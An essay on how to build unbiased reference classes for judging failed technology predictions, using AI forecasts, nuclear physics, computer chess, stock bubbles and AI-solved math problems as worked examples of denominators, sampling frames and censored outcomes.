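# Balanced reference classes of failed optimism and failed pessimism about AI

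## Why a list of wrong predictions proves little

People who argue about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often cite failed predictions. Some recall experts who called a technology impossible shortly before it arrived, and conclude that nobody should rule out very powerful AI. Others recall technologies that frightened people without good cause, and conclude that present fears about AI are probably groundless too. There are many examples of both kinds.

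People who argue that advanced AI is possible often cite an example from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, gave an address in Leicester (Today in Science History). According to the report in The Times, reproduced in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), Rutherford said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then staying in London, read the report and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron hits an atom and releases two neutrons, which hit two more atoms, and so on. Nine years after Rutherford's remark, Enrico Fermi demonstrated the first self-sustaining uranium pile in Chicago, as Wattenberg recounted in *The Birth of the Nuclear Age* (1993). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at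 Berkeley and author of the leading AI textbook, has used the story against people who feel sure that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, cannot exist. If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, part of the online material for a 2025 book on the dangers of AI, also describes Szilard's insight.

The matching argument on the side of safety is that rulers once feared coffee and coffee houses, coffee turned out fine, and so AI will too. The pseudonymous blogger algon33, in *the doomers were right*, names Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, among those who have made this comparison. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #45* reprints part of a social-media thread on the same theme, whose author expected children a decade later to wonder what the fuss over AI had been about. Russell's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re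 Wrong* quotes a more general version from Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI: "At the rise of every technology innovation, people have been scared."

### Alexander's analysis

The essayist Scott Alexander, who thinks AI is dangerous, discussed the coffee argument in a 2024 post on Astral Codex Ten. He at first found it baffling. The argument seemed to be that people who worry about AI are wrong because somebody once worried about coffee and was wrong. The same reasoning would imply that AI is a kind of fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

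Alexander then noticed that the Rutherford story, which he had liked, uses the same reasoning, that because people were wrong to call nuclear reactions impossible, they may be wrong to call superintelligence impossible. He had used this kind of reasoning himself. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), his review of Russell's *Human Compatible*, opens half-jokingly with Clarke's First Law, which says that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible "is very probably wrong". Clarke's law amounts to an error rate for eminent sceptics that isn't based on a count of their predictions.

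The post considers several ways to interpret such an argument. It might be an existence proof, showing that experts have been wrong at least once and that people should therefore be humble. Alexander replies that a single case refutes only someone who claims complete certainty, which few people do. Similarly, the existence of lottery winners doesn't give anyone a reason to expect to win.

A more promising reading is that each story is meant to remind readers of many similar cases. Rutherford stands for failed claims of impossibility, and coffee for moral panics. But both have counterexamples. People worried too little about tobacco and leaded gasoline, and those who said nobody would build a perpetual motion machine were right. Alexander argues that anyone using the coffee heuristic must first show that needless panics are more common than neglected dangers, and anyone using the Rutherford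 heuristic must show that failed claims of impossibility are more common than accurate ones. He places that task somewhere between "nobody has done it" and "impossible in principle", and concedes that insisting on it would eliminate more than 90% of discourse.

Building a balanced reference class seems possible in principle. A researcher can list predictions before checking how any of them turned out, then score them all. The work is laborious and the scoring is open to dispute, but these are practical obstacles.

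One reader of Astral Codex Ten defended the coffee argument better than its usual proponents do. The reader suggested that people are applying a rule of thumb that most threats come to nothing when the person promoting them stands to gain from being believed. This rule is narrower and more plausible than "fears are usually wrong", but it is still a claim about frequency and needs the same count. It also has to fit the case at hand, and another reader objected that ignorance or self-interest does not explain the worries of Russell or of the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

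### Base rates and denominators

A *reference class* is a set of past cases similar enough to a new case to help estimate its chances. A *base rate* is the share of those cases that turned out a given way. The *denominator* is the total number of eligible predictions, right and wrong, used to calculate the failure rate.

Suppose a collector has found 100 experts who said that a technology would never work and who proved mistaken. The sceptics' error rate is the number of failed claims divided by the number of failed and correct claims together. The collection supplies only the 100. The rate depends on how many sceptics were right, and their names are not in the book:

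| Failed sceptics in the collection | Correct sceptics outside it | Denominator | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 100 | 11 | 111 | 90% |

A reader who sees only the collection cannot know which of these four worlds it came from. An expert's "impossible" is excellent evidence in the top row, but one should bet against it in the bottom row. A list of 200 names would not help unless the reader also learned how many sceptics the collector had left out.

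How the collector found a case matters as much as the case itself. Alexander illustrates this with the war in Ukraine. If someone sets out to find arguments that Russia will win and reports that Russia has good tanks, the listener learns almost nothing, since each side would be better at something. If the person was comparing the two armies impartially and happened to look at tanks, the listener learns a little.

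The difference between searching for a failure and drawing a claim at random also matters for sceptics' claims. Someone who searches 10,000 sceptical claims for a failure will find one whether the error rate is 1% or 90%, so finding one doesn't help show which rate is correct. A single claim drawn at random is ninety times as likely to be a failure if the rate is 90% than if it is 1%. Real disagreements are usually less extreme. If the choice is between error rates of 40% and 60%, a randomly drawn claim is only one and a half times as likely to be a failure under the higher rate. Alexander doubts that a single random case would count for much anyway, given how much other evidence people have about whether a thing is dangerous.

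### Four kinds of claim

Anyone counting wrong predictions must also decide which ones to count together. Rutherford's remark was about what a technology could do, while the fear of coffee was about what a product would do to society. Claims about either subject can be positive or negative, which makes four kinds, and some claims of each kind have proved right and others wrong.

| Kind of claim | Meaning | A case that came out right | A case that came out wrong |
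|---|---|---|---|
| Capability optimism | A technology will achieve something, usually by a date | A nuclear chain reaction can release energy on an industrial scale | A computer will be world chess champion by 1968 |
| Capability scepticism | A technology will not achieve something, ever or by a date | Nobody will build a perpetual motion machine | No heavier-than-air flying machine is possible |
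| Warning | A technology will cause a stated harm | Mass marketing of oxycodone will do damage | Violent video games will corrupt the young |
| Reassurance | A technology will not cause a stated harm | The alarm over video games is baseless | The alarm over oxycodone is baseless |

The video-game entries follow Alexander, who classes the alarm over video games as a moral panic. The oxycodone example comes from the journalist Matthew Yglesias, whose reply to the coffee thread appears in *AI #45*. He pointed out that someone could have written the same mocking thread about people who worried about crack in the 1980s.

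A warning and a reassurance about the same harm are opposites, so when one fails the other succeeds. But when a forecast about AI's capabilities includes a date, the optimist and the sceptic can both be wrong. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, forecast in 1958 that a computer would take the world chess title within ten years. The online archive Boys Who Cried AI lists the forecast as incorrect, because no computer did so until Deep Blue in 1997. A sceptic who had answered "not in ten years" would have been right, but one who had answered "never" would also have been wrong, so whether the sceptics were wrong about chess depends on which sceptics one means.

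The two stock arguments do not answer each other, because one concerns capability and the other concerns harm. One can hold that Rutherford's mistake should make people slower to call superintelligence impossible, and that the history of coffee should make them slower to fear it. But a warning about superintelligent machines presupposes that somebody can build them, so scepticism about the capability can also serve as reassurance about the harm. Russell gives the example of a report in which the AI100 organization wrote that superhuman robots were not on the horizon "or probably even possible". He also reports hearing AI researchers argue that machines have never killed millions of people, so by induction they never will. Evidence about the sceptics' record bears on the AI100 claim, but it has no direct bearing on the researchers' argument, which concerns only harm.

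Some lists record whether opponents stopped a technology, which is different from whether their predictions were correct. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* lists a Venetian monk who attacked the printing press in the 1470s, complaints about newspapers and radio, and the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. All of them failed to stop the technology, but that does not make their warnings false. The same article describes severe displacement of workers in early industrial Britain and about three decades in which productivity rose while wages and living standards did not. The Luddites therefore have a fair claim to have been right about what the machines would do to their livelihoods.

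### Whether the stock examples are failures at all

A failure rate also needs a sound numerator, and both famous cases are shakier than the usual telling suggests.

Rutherford's reported words do not mention chain reactions, though in Alexander's version he declared them impossible less than 24 hours before Szilard discovered how they could work. Rutherford was discussing bombarding atoms with protons from a new accelerator. Backreaction considers his verdict reasonable in that context, since powering anything that way would be about as efficient as making antimatter at CERN for fuel. Europhysics News (2011) also judges the remark true of a single reaction. But his sentence about "moonshine" covered more than the experiment, and on a plain reading it was wrong.

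Rutherford may not have believed his own prediction. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* credits him with understanding the atom's store of energy better than anyone and with fearing its release. The historian John Jenkin, whom Backreaction cites, suggests that Rutherford's public dismissals were a deliberate policy to disguise and postpone the prospect of a terrible weapon. This is a conjecture about motive, but if it is correct, the most famous failed prediction in this debate was not sincere.

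The dramatic timing is doubtful too. In *A Point of View*, the historian Lisa Jardine points out that Szilard told the story in two ways. In one version the idea came to him at once, on 12 September, and in the other it came in early October, after weeks of brooding. Jardine prefers October, partly because Szilard recalled having a heavy cold at the time of the lecture, but she calls her choice surmise.

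Szilard did not have a workable scheme either. On the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein examined Szilard's 1934 patent and found that its main example passed neutrons back and forth between carbon and beryllium, using a double neutron that nobody had observed. Szilard knew of no element that would do what the idea required, and nuclear fission, which it needed, was not discovered until the end of 1938. Wellerstein concludes that a physicist in 1934 or 1935 could reasonably have dismissed the patent. So a sceptic can reason well and still end up on the list of failures. According to If Anyone Builds It, Fermi first answered "Nuts!" when asked about chain reactions, then put the chance at 10 percent when questioned further. Someone compiling wrong predictions could present the first answer as a blunder, but the second is an ordinary probability estimate that one success does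 not refute.

Coffee has the reverse problem, because the fear was partly justified. Rulers regarded coffee houses as breeding grounds for revolution, and Charles II tried to ban them in England in 1675. A footnote to the Astral Codex Ten post observes that organising in coffee houses did contribute to the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which drove out Charles's brother and successor, and later to the French Revolution. For a king worried about his throne, the warning was sound. (Coffee's later career as a case in health regulation involves a different warning about a different harm.)

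### Catalogues and their collectors

To some extent, people probably remember stories of pompous experts who said "impossible" best because they enjoy them, and this may skew the record toward such cases. Two readers of Astral Codex Ten made related suggestions, though neither offered data. One suggested that people remember humiliating expert errors more vividly than disasters that experts foresaw and prevented. The other added that people can come to remember prevented disasters as errors, citing the Y2K computer bug and the ozone layer.

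But there are also collections of forecasts that promised too much. The marketing scholar Steven Schnaars gathered market forecasts of this kind, and Boys Who Cried AI does something similar for AI. Its preface describes "forecasts, made in earnest, that the calendar has since refuted", along with forecasts still open, and gives a total of 37 records from 1958 to 2026. Of 34 entries in the list, 14 are open and 20 are closed, all 20 with the verdict "incorrect".

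The archive includes only forecasts that were refuted or are still open, so its failure rate of 20 out of 20 is a result of the entry rule. The rate would be 100% whether AI optimists had been wrong nearly always or only occasionally, so it can't be used as a base rate. The compilers say they intend neither ridicule nor vindication, and the individual entries may be useful history.

The direction of the slant thus depends on the collector's purpose. Someone promoting almost any technology can make use of failed sceptics. The journalist Derek Thompson, in a reply that also appears in *AI #45*, recalled that cryptocurrency enthusiasts constantly reminded critics of people who had doubted earlier inventions. He parodied this argument by replacing the cryptocurrency with a styrofoam cup on a string and noting that critics "also said that about the steam engine".

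Putting two slanted collections side by side does not cancel the slants. If we add 20 failed optimists to the 100 failed sceptics from before, sceptics make up five-sixths of the failures. This doesn't show that scepticism is the more common mistake, because the error rates depend on how many claims each group made. If the sceptics made 10,000 claims in all and the optimists 25, the same 120 failures give error rates of 1% for sceptics and 80% for optimists. If the sceptics made 125 claims and the optimists 2,000, the rates are reversed.

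## Where to draw the predictions from

An unbiased count starts with a *sampling frame*, a rule fixed in advance for which predictions to include, such as "every prediction printed in this magazine between 1960 and 1970." The rule should be definite enough that two people applying it separately would get nearly the same list.

Predictions can be drawn from documents, people, propositions or a register of forecasts. Each source leaves out different predictions, so the same history can yield different failure rates.

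### Four sampling frames

The simplest source of predictions is a fixed set of documents. The researcher picks them by a rule, such as every issue of a computing magazine over ten years, and writes down what counts as a prediction. Two people then read everything, mark each passage that fits the definition, and settle their disagreements. Nobody looks up outcomes until this is done. Carie Mullins's study of long-range technology forecasts also started from published documents.

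Reading whole documents brings in dull predictions along with bold ones, but it misses those that people made only in conversation or letters, or kept to themselves. The documents also reflect what editors chose to publish. A magazine for computer enthusiasts has little reason to commission an article arguing that little will change in the next ten years, so it will contain many optimists and few sceptics. Counting its predictions could still give a fair error rate for the optimists who wrote there.

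A researcher can instead start with people. The names should come from a list that somebody else made for another purpose, such as the membership of a scientific academy in 1960. The researcher then looks for every prediction each person made, including the forgotten ones. Dan Luu, for instance, worked from a list of well-known futurists.

A list of people compiled after the outcome is known can favor those who were right. For example, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award, the main prize in computer science, because neural networks, which many colleagues had doubted, turned out to work. A sample of Turing Award winners therefore includes people whose optimism proved correct and leaves out equally confident people whose methods failed. A membership list from before the outcome avoids this bias, though it still omits outsiders. Prolific forecasters can also skew the sample. If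 one person made 200 predictions and fifty others made two each, that person supplies two-thirds of the total. Averaging within each person first, then across people, gives everyone equal weight.

The third option is a fixed list of propositions, such as "a computer will beat the world chess champion". For each one the researcher looks equally hard for people who affirmed it and people who denied it, records their exact words and dates, and scores both sides against the same event. This makes optimists and sceptics easier to compare, since they were answering the same question. But it misses developments that nobody argued about beforehand, which include some of the biggest surprises. Hindsight can also affect the choice of propositions. Someone writing the list today will think of chess because computers eventually won. It is safer to take them from a source written at the time, such as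 a survey.

The last source is forecasts that people registered before the outcome, in a survey, on a forecasting site or through a bet. The wording and the deadline are on record, and nobody can quietly drop the failures. But these registers cover few years and mostly near-term questions, because organisers want answers while people are still interested. They also cover only the people who chose to take part. A researcher studying forecasts made in 1965 will usually have to go back to documents.

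### Chess as a worked example

Simon and Newell's forecast of a computer chess champion is a good test of the proposition frame, because it had a date and sceptics responded to it. Simon first gave it in a talk in November 1957, before it appeared in print. The *signed error*, the date of the event minus the date forecast, is 29 years, measured from the 1968 deadline to Deep Blue's victory. A positive number means the forecast was too early.

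The best-known sceptic of the period was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus observed that no program could yet play even amateur chess, although one was supposed to become world champion within two years. Dreyfus was right to doubt that deadline. In 1967 Mac Hack, a program written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, beat Dreyfus at chess, and AI researchers gladly took the result as a refutation. Dreyfus replied that the paper had described the programs of 1965 and had not claimed that later programs could never play well.

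Two later sceptics made clearer predictions. In 1968 David Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, bet several AI researchers that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. He thought a program that good would need general intelligence and might get bored with chess.

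| Statement | Claim | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | A computer will be world champion within ten years | Wrong, 29 years too early |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Programs are far too weak for the deadline to be credible | Right about the deadline |
| Levy, 1968 | No computer will beat Levy in a match within ten years | Right |
| Hofstadter, 1979 | No program that only plays chess will beat everyone | Wrong; Deep Blue only played chess |

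A collector who wanted an example of failed scepticism could take Hofstadter and ignore Levy, or could turn Dreyfus's description into a "never".

These are four famous statements, so they do not provide an error rate. A proper study would search the chess magazines, conference proceedings and newspapers of the period for both optimistic and pessimistic predictions. It would also need predictions about many developments besides computer chess. Everyone in the table was forecasting the same development, and fifty more opinions about it would add little to what we know about technology forecasts in general.

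Under the document frame, anyone who samples Simon and Newell's paper has to score all four of its forecasts. Besides the chess forecast, they predicted that within ten years a computer would prove an important new mathematical theorem, a computer would write music of real aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Critics could argue for a long time about the music and the psychology. The chess forecast is much easier to score, which is probably one reason people keep quoting it.

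### Which innovations had bubbles

Economists have faced the same sampling problem with stock market bubbles. A bubble is a kind of failed optimism, although investors are usually wrong about profits rather than what a technology can do. In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, Pástor and Veronesi quote The Economist's 2000 claim that "Every previous technological revolution has created a speculative bubble." Testing this claim requires a list of technologies compiled without bubbles in mind.

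Goldfarb and Kirsch made such a list in *Bubbles and Crashes*. They explain why it is needed with the example of a racehorse breeder who finds that most Triple Crown winners ate more oats and grains than vegetables. The breeder has no reason to change any horse's diet until he knows what the losers ate, because they may have eaten the same. Studies of bubbles had mostly looked only at cases where a bubble occurred. Goldfarb and Kirsch instead started with major innovations that research on long waves in the economy had picked for their economic importance, and then asked which ones had set off speculation.

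Goldfarb and Kirsch's introduction describes 58 innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970, while their publisher describes the sample as 88 technologies over 150 years. Both numbers are correct. Goldfarb and Kirsch developed their theory of what causes bubbles on the 58, then tested it on a separate set of 30 more recent technologies, including the internet, liquid crystal displays and laparoscopic surgery. This prevented them from adjusting the theory to fit the cases they would test it on.

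The introduction reports that some innovations had bubbles and others did not, but it gives no overall rate. This contradicts The Economist if "technological revolution" covers every innovation on the list. A single percentage would also depend on difficult judgements about what counts as a bubble. In their opening comparison of four technologies, Goldfarb and Kirsch find a boom and bust in radio, weaker ones in television and the telephone, and no speculation in insulin. The bubble rate for these four is one in four or three in four, depending on how strict the standard is.

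The telephone shows why the judgement is hard. In 1879 investors would pay only about $50 for shares in Bell's company with a face value of $100. After a legal settlement with its main rival, Western Union, the last of those shares sold for $600. A later Bell stock rose from $145 in October 1881 to $296 in March 1883, fell to $150 by the summer of 1884, and then recovered to between $200 and $230. Goldfarb and Kirsch leave open whether this was a bubble. They call a boom and bust a bubble only if investors were being fooled, so they look for an influx of inexperienced buyers or evidence that people were justifying prices with foolish arguments. The records do not settle whether investors in the early Bell shares were being fooled.

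In *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (2018), Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues examined 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000 and found bubbles in 73% of them, or about 37. They defined a bubble by price alone, as a rapid rise and then a fall in the stock of the firm that commercialised the innovation. This definition doesn't require judging whether investors were foolish, so a reasonable bet that went wrong can count as a bubble.

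The choice of innovations also affects how common and how large bubbles appear. Sorescu and colleagues could include only innovations whose parent firm had a stock price. Goldfarb and Kirsch's list includes technologies that investors could not bet on directly, either because no publicly traded company was developing them or because the companies that were had many other businesses. Such technologies cannot have a bubble of their own, so including them lowers the rate. *Two Centuries of Epochal Innovation and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2014), an earlier working paper from the Sorescu team, covered only 16 "epochal" innovations. The team's 2018 study found larger bubbles around more radical innovations, so a short list of epochal ones probably makes bubbles look larger than a longer list would.

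The unit of counting can change the answer. Charles Brush's electric arc lighting set off a speculative bubble in London in 1882. In Cleveland, where Brush had first demonstrated it, wealthy local investors held the shares, the public had little chance to trade them, and no bubble formed. Counting by technology gives one bubble in one case, while counting by city gives one in two.

The rate is much lower for the stock market as a whole. *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) compared each month's price with the price three years earlier. The market had risen by at least 50% in 394 of roughly 2,700 observations, and in 50 of those 394 cases it lost the entire gain within five years. That is about 13%, the relevant figure for someone who already knows that prices have risen sharply. The paper concludes that bubbles are "extremely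 rare" because it divides the 50 cases by all 2,700 observations, which gives less than 2%. An earlier study of stock markets around the world, *Bubble Investing* (Goetzmann, 2015), found that about 10% of markets that doubled in value gave back their gains.

| Starting point | Share followed by a bubble | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A major innovation, judged by its parent firm's stock | 73% | Sorescu and colleagues |
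| A rise of at least 50% in the US market over three years | About 13% | Calculated from Goetzmann and colleagues |
| A doubling in a national stock market | About 10% | Goetzmann |
| Any month in the US market since 1792 | Under 2% | Goetzmann and colleagues |

People could cite the 73% figure to argue that AI stocks are in a bubble, or the 2% figure to argue that they are not. Both figures are accurate, but they measure different things. The 73% is closer to the case of AI, a major innovation with publicly traded firms behind it. However, it is the chance of a bubble at some time after commercialisation, so an investor cannot use it to tell whether one is under way now.

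These figures don't measure how often people get excited about technologies that fail. Both teams began with *major* innovations, the ones that turned out to matter, so their samples mostly leave out technologies that attracted money and then disappeared. A bubble can also accompany success. Sorescu and colleagues found that an investor who bought at the start of a typical bubble and held to the end still earned more than a normal return.

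### Open problems in mathematics

The question of denominators came up again in 2026, when companies reported a series of AI results in mathematics without always saying how many problems they had tried. In August the newsletter Understanding AI noted the lack of good evidence about how many problems an OpenAI model had tried to get one set of results. Noam Brown of OpenAI had mentioned failed attempts, but not how many. The newsletter guessed that the model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried.

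For its next large release, OpenAI did say how many problems it had given its model. On 6 October it published papers on 372 of about 4,000 open problems, or about 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that this is a remarkable achievement but a lower rate than the 45% in an earlier announcement. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved, and counting only those lowers the rate to about 6%. The gap between 45% and 9% presumably has a lot to do with which problems were in each set.

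A company can raise or lower its own success rate by choosing easier or harder problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) avoids this by ranking open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them, then counting how many have been resolved. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. No AI company chose the list, and the same list is the denominator for earlier decades, so the comparison over time is fair.

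The ranking also provides a test of the common sceptical claim that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which disprove a conjecture with a single case. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. OpenAI's release had a similar share, 78 out of 372. Someone working from memorable examples could easily have accepted the claim.

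Mentions are only a rough guide to importance, though. A problem may appear in many papers because it is easy to state or because many other results depend on it. *About FrontierMath* describes an alternative, a collection of open problems that the research group Epoch AI sorted by significance with mathematicians' help. In August 2026, Understanding AI reported that AI had solved 3 of the 50, mostly less interesting ones. Leech and colleagues mention another ranking, in which AI systems chose the top 500 open problems. The October release claimed proofs of 90 of those. These figures come from different months when progress was very fast, so the choice of frame explains only part of the difference between them.

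A fixed list can also contain mistakes. The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. Some had been solved years earlier, but the site still listed them as open. A measure of recent progress based on these changes would have counted some old proofs as new.

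These counts of what AI achieved do not on their own show whether anyone's forecast was right. But a researcher could take the 100 problems in djbinder's ranking and look for earlier statements, on both sides, about whether AI would solve each one. Most of the work would be finding sceptics, because few people write down that they do not expect something to happen.

### Doubts that nobody wrote down

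Two days after the October release, the mathematics blog Proofs and Prompts began collecting reactions. In its *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens said he had thought one result, the "quasi-Riemann" theorem, was "complete science fiction". The theorem limits where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, and so how irregularly the prime numbers can be spaced. Leech and colleagues quote another mathematician, Frank Calegari, who said "no one ever imagined" proving it without also proving the full Riemann hypothesis.

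Both remarks describe doubts that became public only after they had been proved wrong. If a researcher adds such remarks to a record of predictions, the sceptics' error rate will be too high. OpenAI's model failed to produce a publishable result on more than 3,600 of the problems it attempted. Many mathematicians would no doubt have correctly called those problems too hard for it, but no one sought their reactions for a blog post. A count should therefore exclude doubts that people report only afterwards, even when they are clearly sincere. Sceptics will still be under-represented, and the only complete remedy is to ask people for probabilities in advance.

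### Fame and repetition

Even a careful search favors famous predictions, because they are easier to find. In the Maryland Today interview *Exploring Bubble Trouble*, Kirsch said that the railway and dot-com booms were so important that they came to define their eras. Most people asked for examples involving new technologies and the stock market will think of those. They are unlikely to think of phototypesetting or the automatic watch, which Goldfarb and Kirsch had to examine because both were on the list.

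A researcher can partly correct for fame by setting the search procedure in advance and using it for every person or proposition. For example, they might search the same archives for two hours each time and record the searches that find nothing. Reporting results separately for predictions that appear in popular collections and those that do not also helps. If the two groups have very different failure rates, the collections are a poor guide.

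Repetition makes a sample look larger than it is. Luke Muehlhauser has drawn attention to how narrow the pool of early AI forecasters was. When people work together, read the same papers and rely on the same assumption, their forecasts tend to fail or succeed together. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size. If every pair among *n* forecasts has a correlation of ρ in whether they come true, then the *n* forecasts give about as much information about the failure rate as

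n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 20 forecasts and a correlation of 0.5, the answer is about 1.9. So twenty colleagues who all expected human-level AI by the same year may amount to two cases.

The stock market figures have the same weakness. Goetzmann and colleagues used overlapping three-year periods, so a single event such as the crash of October 1929 appears in many of them. They warn that the ten reversals they found after the market doubled may come from only one or two episodes. Grouping related forecasts and counting each group once gives a smaller sample that better reflects the number of independent cases.

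### Sayings that nobody said

Some famous predictions should not be in the record. Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers, but nobody has found a source from the time. IBM's own archivists suggest that the story grew out of remarks his son, Thomas Watson Jr., made at a shareholders' meeting in 1953. He said that IBM had taken the plans for a new machine, the 701, to about 20 potential customers, expecting five orders, and had come back with 18. He was describing a sales trip for one expensive model and made no forecast about the world market.

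Another popular example is "Everything that can be invented has been invented," which many collections attribute to Charles Duell, the US patent commissioner, in 1899. Duell's report for that year does not contain the line and describes a growing number of patents. The librarian Samuel Sass, writing in the Skeptical Inquirer in 1989, traced the attribution to a 1981 book of mistaken predictions, from which a later collection had copied it. An earlier commissioner, Henry Ellsworth, had expressed a similar idea in 1843, when he wrote that progress seemed to signal "that period when human improvement must end". Ellsworth meant this as a compliment to inventors, and in the same report he prepared for more patents.

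Both sayings became examples of failed scepticism, though the real statements were closer to optimism. A researcher should include a quotation only after finding it in a document from the time and reading the passage around it. The same standard has to apply to embarrassing quotations from optimists, because checking only the sceptics' quotations would bias the count.

### Using language models to find predictions

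Reading an archive in full used to be too slow for most researchers, but language models can now do it cheaply. In December 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, used GPT-5.1 to review all 930 discussions that had reached the front page of the technology forum Hacker News in December 2015, which cost about $60. For each discussion, the model described what had happened since, picked out the most prescient and most mistaken comments, and graded the commenters.

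The discussions were a good document frame because they were chosen only by date and front-page appearance. But asking for the best and worst comments again favors memorable examples. The model also identified predictions and graded them in one step, with the outcomes available to it, so it may have classified a vague remark as a forecast because something similar later happened. Karpathy published the project as an experiment and did not compare the grades with those of human readers, so its error rate is unknown.

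Error rates are available for a related task, extracting factual claims from text. Dasha Metropolitansky and Jonathan Larson of Microsoft Research reported in 2025 that the source sentence supported 99% of the claims their tool, Claimify, extracted. This suggests that invented claims may be rare. But predictions are harder to extract because people often hedge them, imply them or make them as jokes, and a model that invents none can still miss many.

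Omissions matter most when they are uneven between failed and correct predictions. Suppose an archive contains 1,000 predictions, of which 400 failed, and a model finds 90% of the failed ones but only 60% of the correct ones because those were worded more cautiously. It will return 360 of each, making the failure rate appear to be 50% instead of 40%. To correct this, people can read a random sample of the documents and measure what share of each group the model found. Dividing 360 by 0.9 and 360 by 0.6 then recovers the original 400 and 600. The model should extract the predictions first, from text with no information about later events, and the researcher should freeze that list before any person or model starts scoring it.

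## Deciding when a prediction has failed

After freezing the list, the researcher has to score each prediction, and some kinds can fail much more easily than others. A prediction that a technology will arrive within 20 years fails if the technology hasn't arrived by then. If someone predicts that it will never arrive, its arrival would refute them, but no amount of waiting can confirm that they were right. A prediction that it will arrive some day can be confirmed in the same way, but no delay can refute it.

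### Claims with and without a deadline

Suppose experts argued about ten technologies in the same year. Three of the ten arrived by year 20 and seven by year 60, and the other three are still missing. If people made all four of the following claims about every technology, the scores would be:

| Claim | Right at year 20 | Right at year 60 |
|---|---|---|
| It will arrive within 20 years | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
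| It will not arrive within 20 years | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| It will never arrive | 7 of 10 so far | 3 of 10 so far |
| It will arrive some day | 3 of 10, with 7 open | 7 of 10, with 3 open |

Claims with a 20-year deadline get their final scores at year 20. The optimists who said "within 20 years" were right about three of ten technologies, and the four that arrived later don't change that score. The pessimists who said "never" look 70% right at year 20 but 30% right at year 60, even though their predictions didn't change.

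Which side looks worse can depend on when the predictions are checked. If a technology arrives between year 20 and year 60, then at year 20 the "never" camp looks far more accurate than the "within 20 years" camp, and at year 60 the two look equally bad. Collections of old quotations make sceptics look bad partly because a "never" from 1900 has had more than a century to fail, while a "within 20 years" from 1900 came due in 1920.

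Comparing claims that share a deadline is fairer, since exactly one of "within 20 years" and "not within 20 years" will be right. For undated claims, the researcher can choose a few horizons in advance, such as 20, 40 and 60 years, and report how many "never" claims had failed by each. Some people who say "never" probably mean "not in any period worth planning for", but a researcher who picks a deadline for them is guessing and may favor one side.

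### Open cases and the Kaplan-Meier estimate

A prediction is *censored* when its outcome is still unknown because the event may yet happen. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are alive when a trial ends. They may know that a patient survived for at least five years, but not how long the patient will live. Leaving these patients out would make the treatment look worse than it is, and assuming they never die would make it look better.

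The usual solution is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which works equally well for technologies that have not arrived. It gives S(t), the estimated share still missing after t years:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over the arrival times up to t

Here d is the number of technologies that arrive at a given time, and n is the number that were still missing, and still under observation, just before. Suppose the seven arrivals in the example came in years 5, 12, 20, 30, 38, 47 and 60. Then

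S(20) = 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 = 0.7

S(60) = 0.7 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 = 0.3

Simple counting gives the same two numbers, because the researcher watched all ten technologies for the full 60 years. The method becomes useful when some of the claims are more recent. Suppose that people made two of the ten only 25 years ago, about the technology that will arrive in year 47 and about one of the three that will still be missing at year 60. Both drop out of n after year 25, which leaves five technologies under observation. Three of those five arrive, in years 30, 38 and 60:

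S(60) = 0.7 × 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.28

This is close to the true 30%. Counting the two recent cases as successes for the "never" camp would have given 40%, and excluding them would have given 25%.

The estimate assumes that the technologies in recent claims are about as likely to arrive as those in older ones. That may be false if people built the easy things first and now argue about hard ones. The estimate also rests on only ten cases, so a rough 95% interval around the 0.3 runs from almost zero to nearly 0.6. The curve stops at year 60, so it cannot show whether the last three technologies will arrive in year 61 or never.

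### Fusion

Fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, is the standard example of a technology that never arrives. Whether a forecast about it failed depends on the deadline and on which event the forecaster had in mind. At a United Nations conference in 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that somebody would find a way to release fusion energy under control within two decades. Nobody had done so in any useful quantity by 1975, so the forecast failed. The signed error is 16 years if the event is the burst of more than a megawatt from the JET machine in England in 1991, and 47 years if it is the first reaction to give out more energy than it took in. If Bhabha meant a working power source, the signed error can't be calculated yet.

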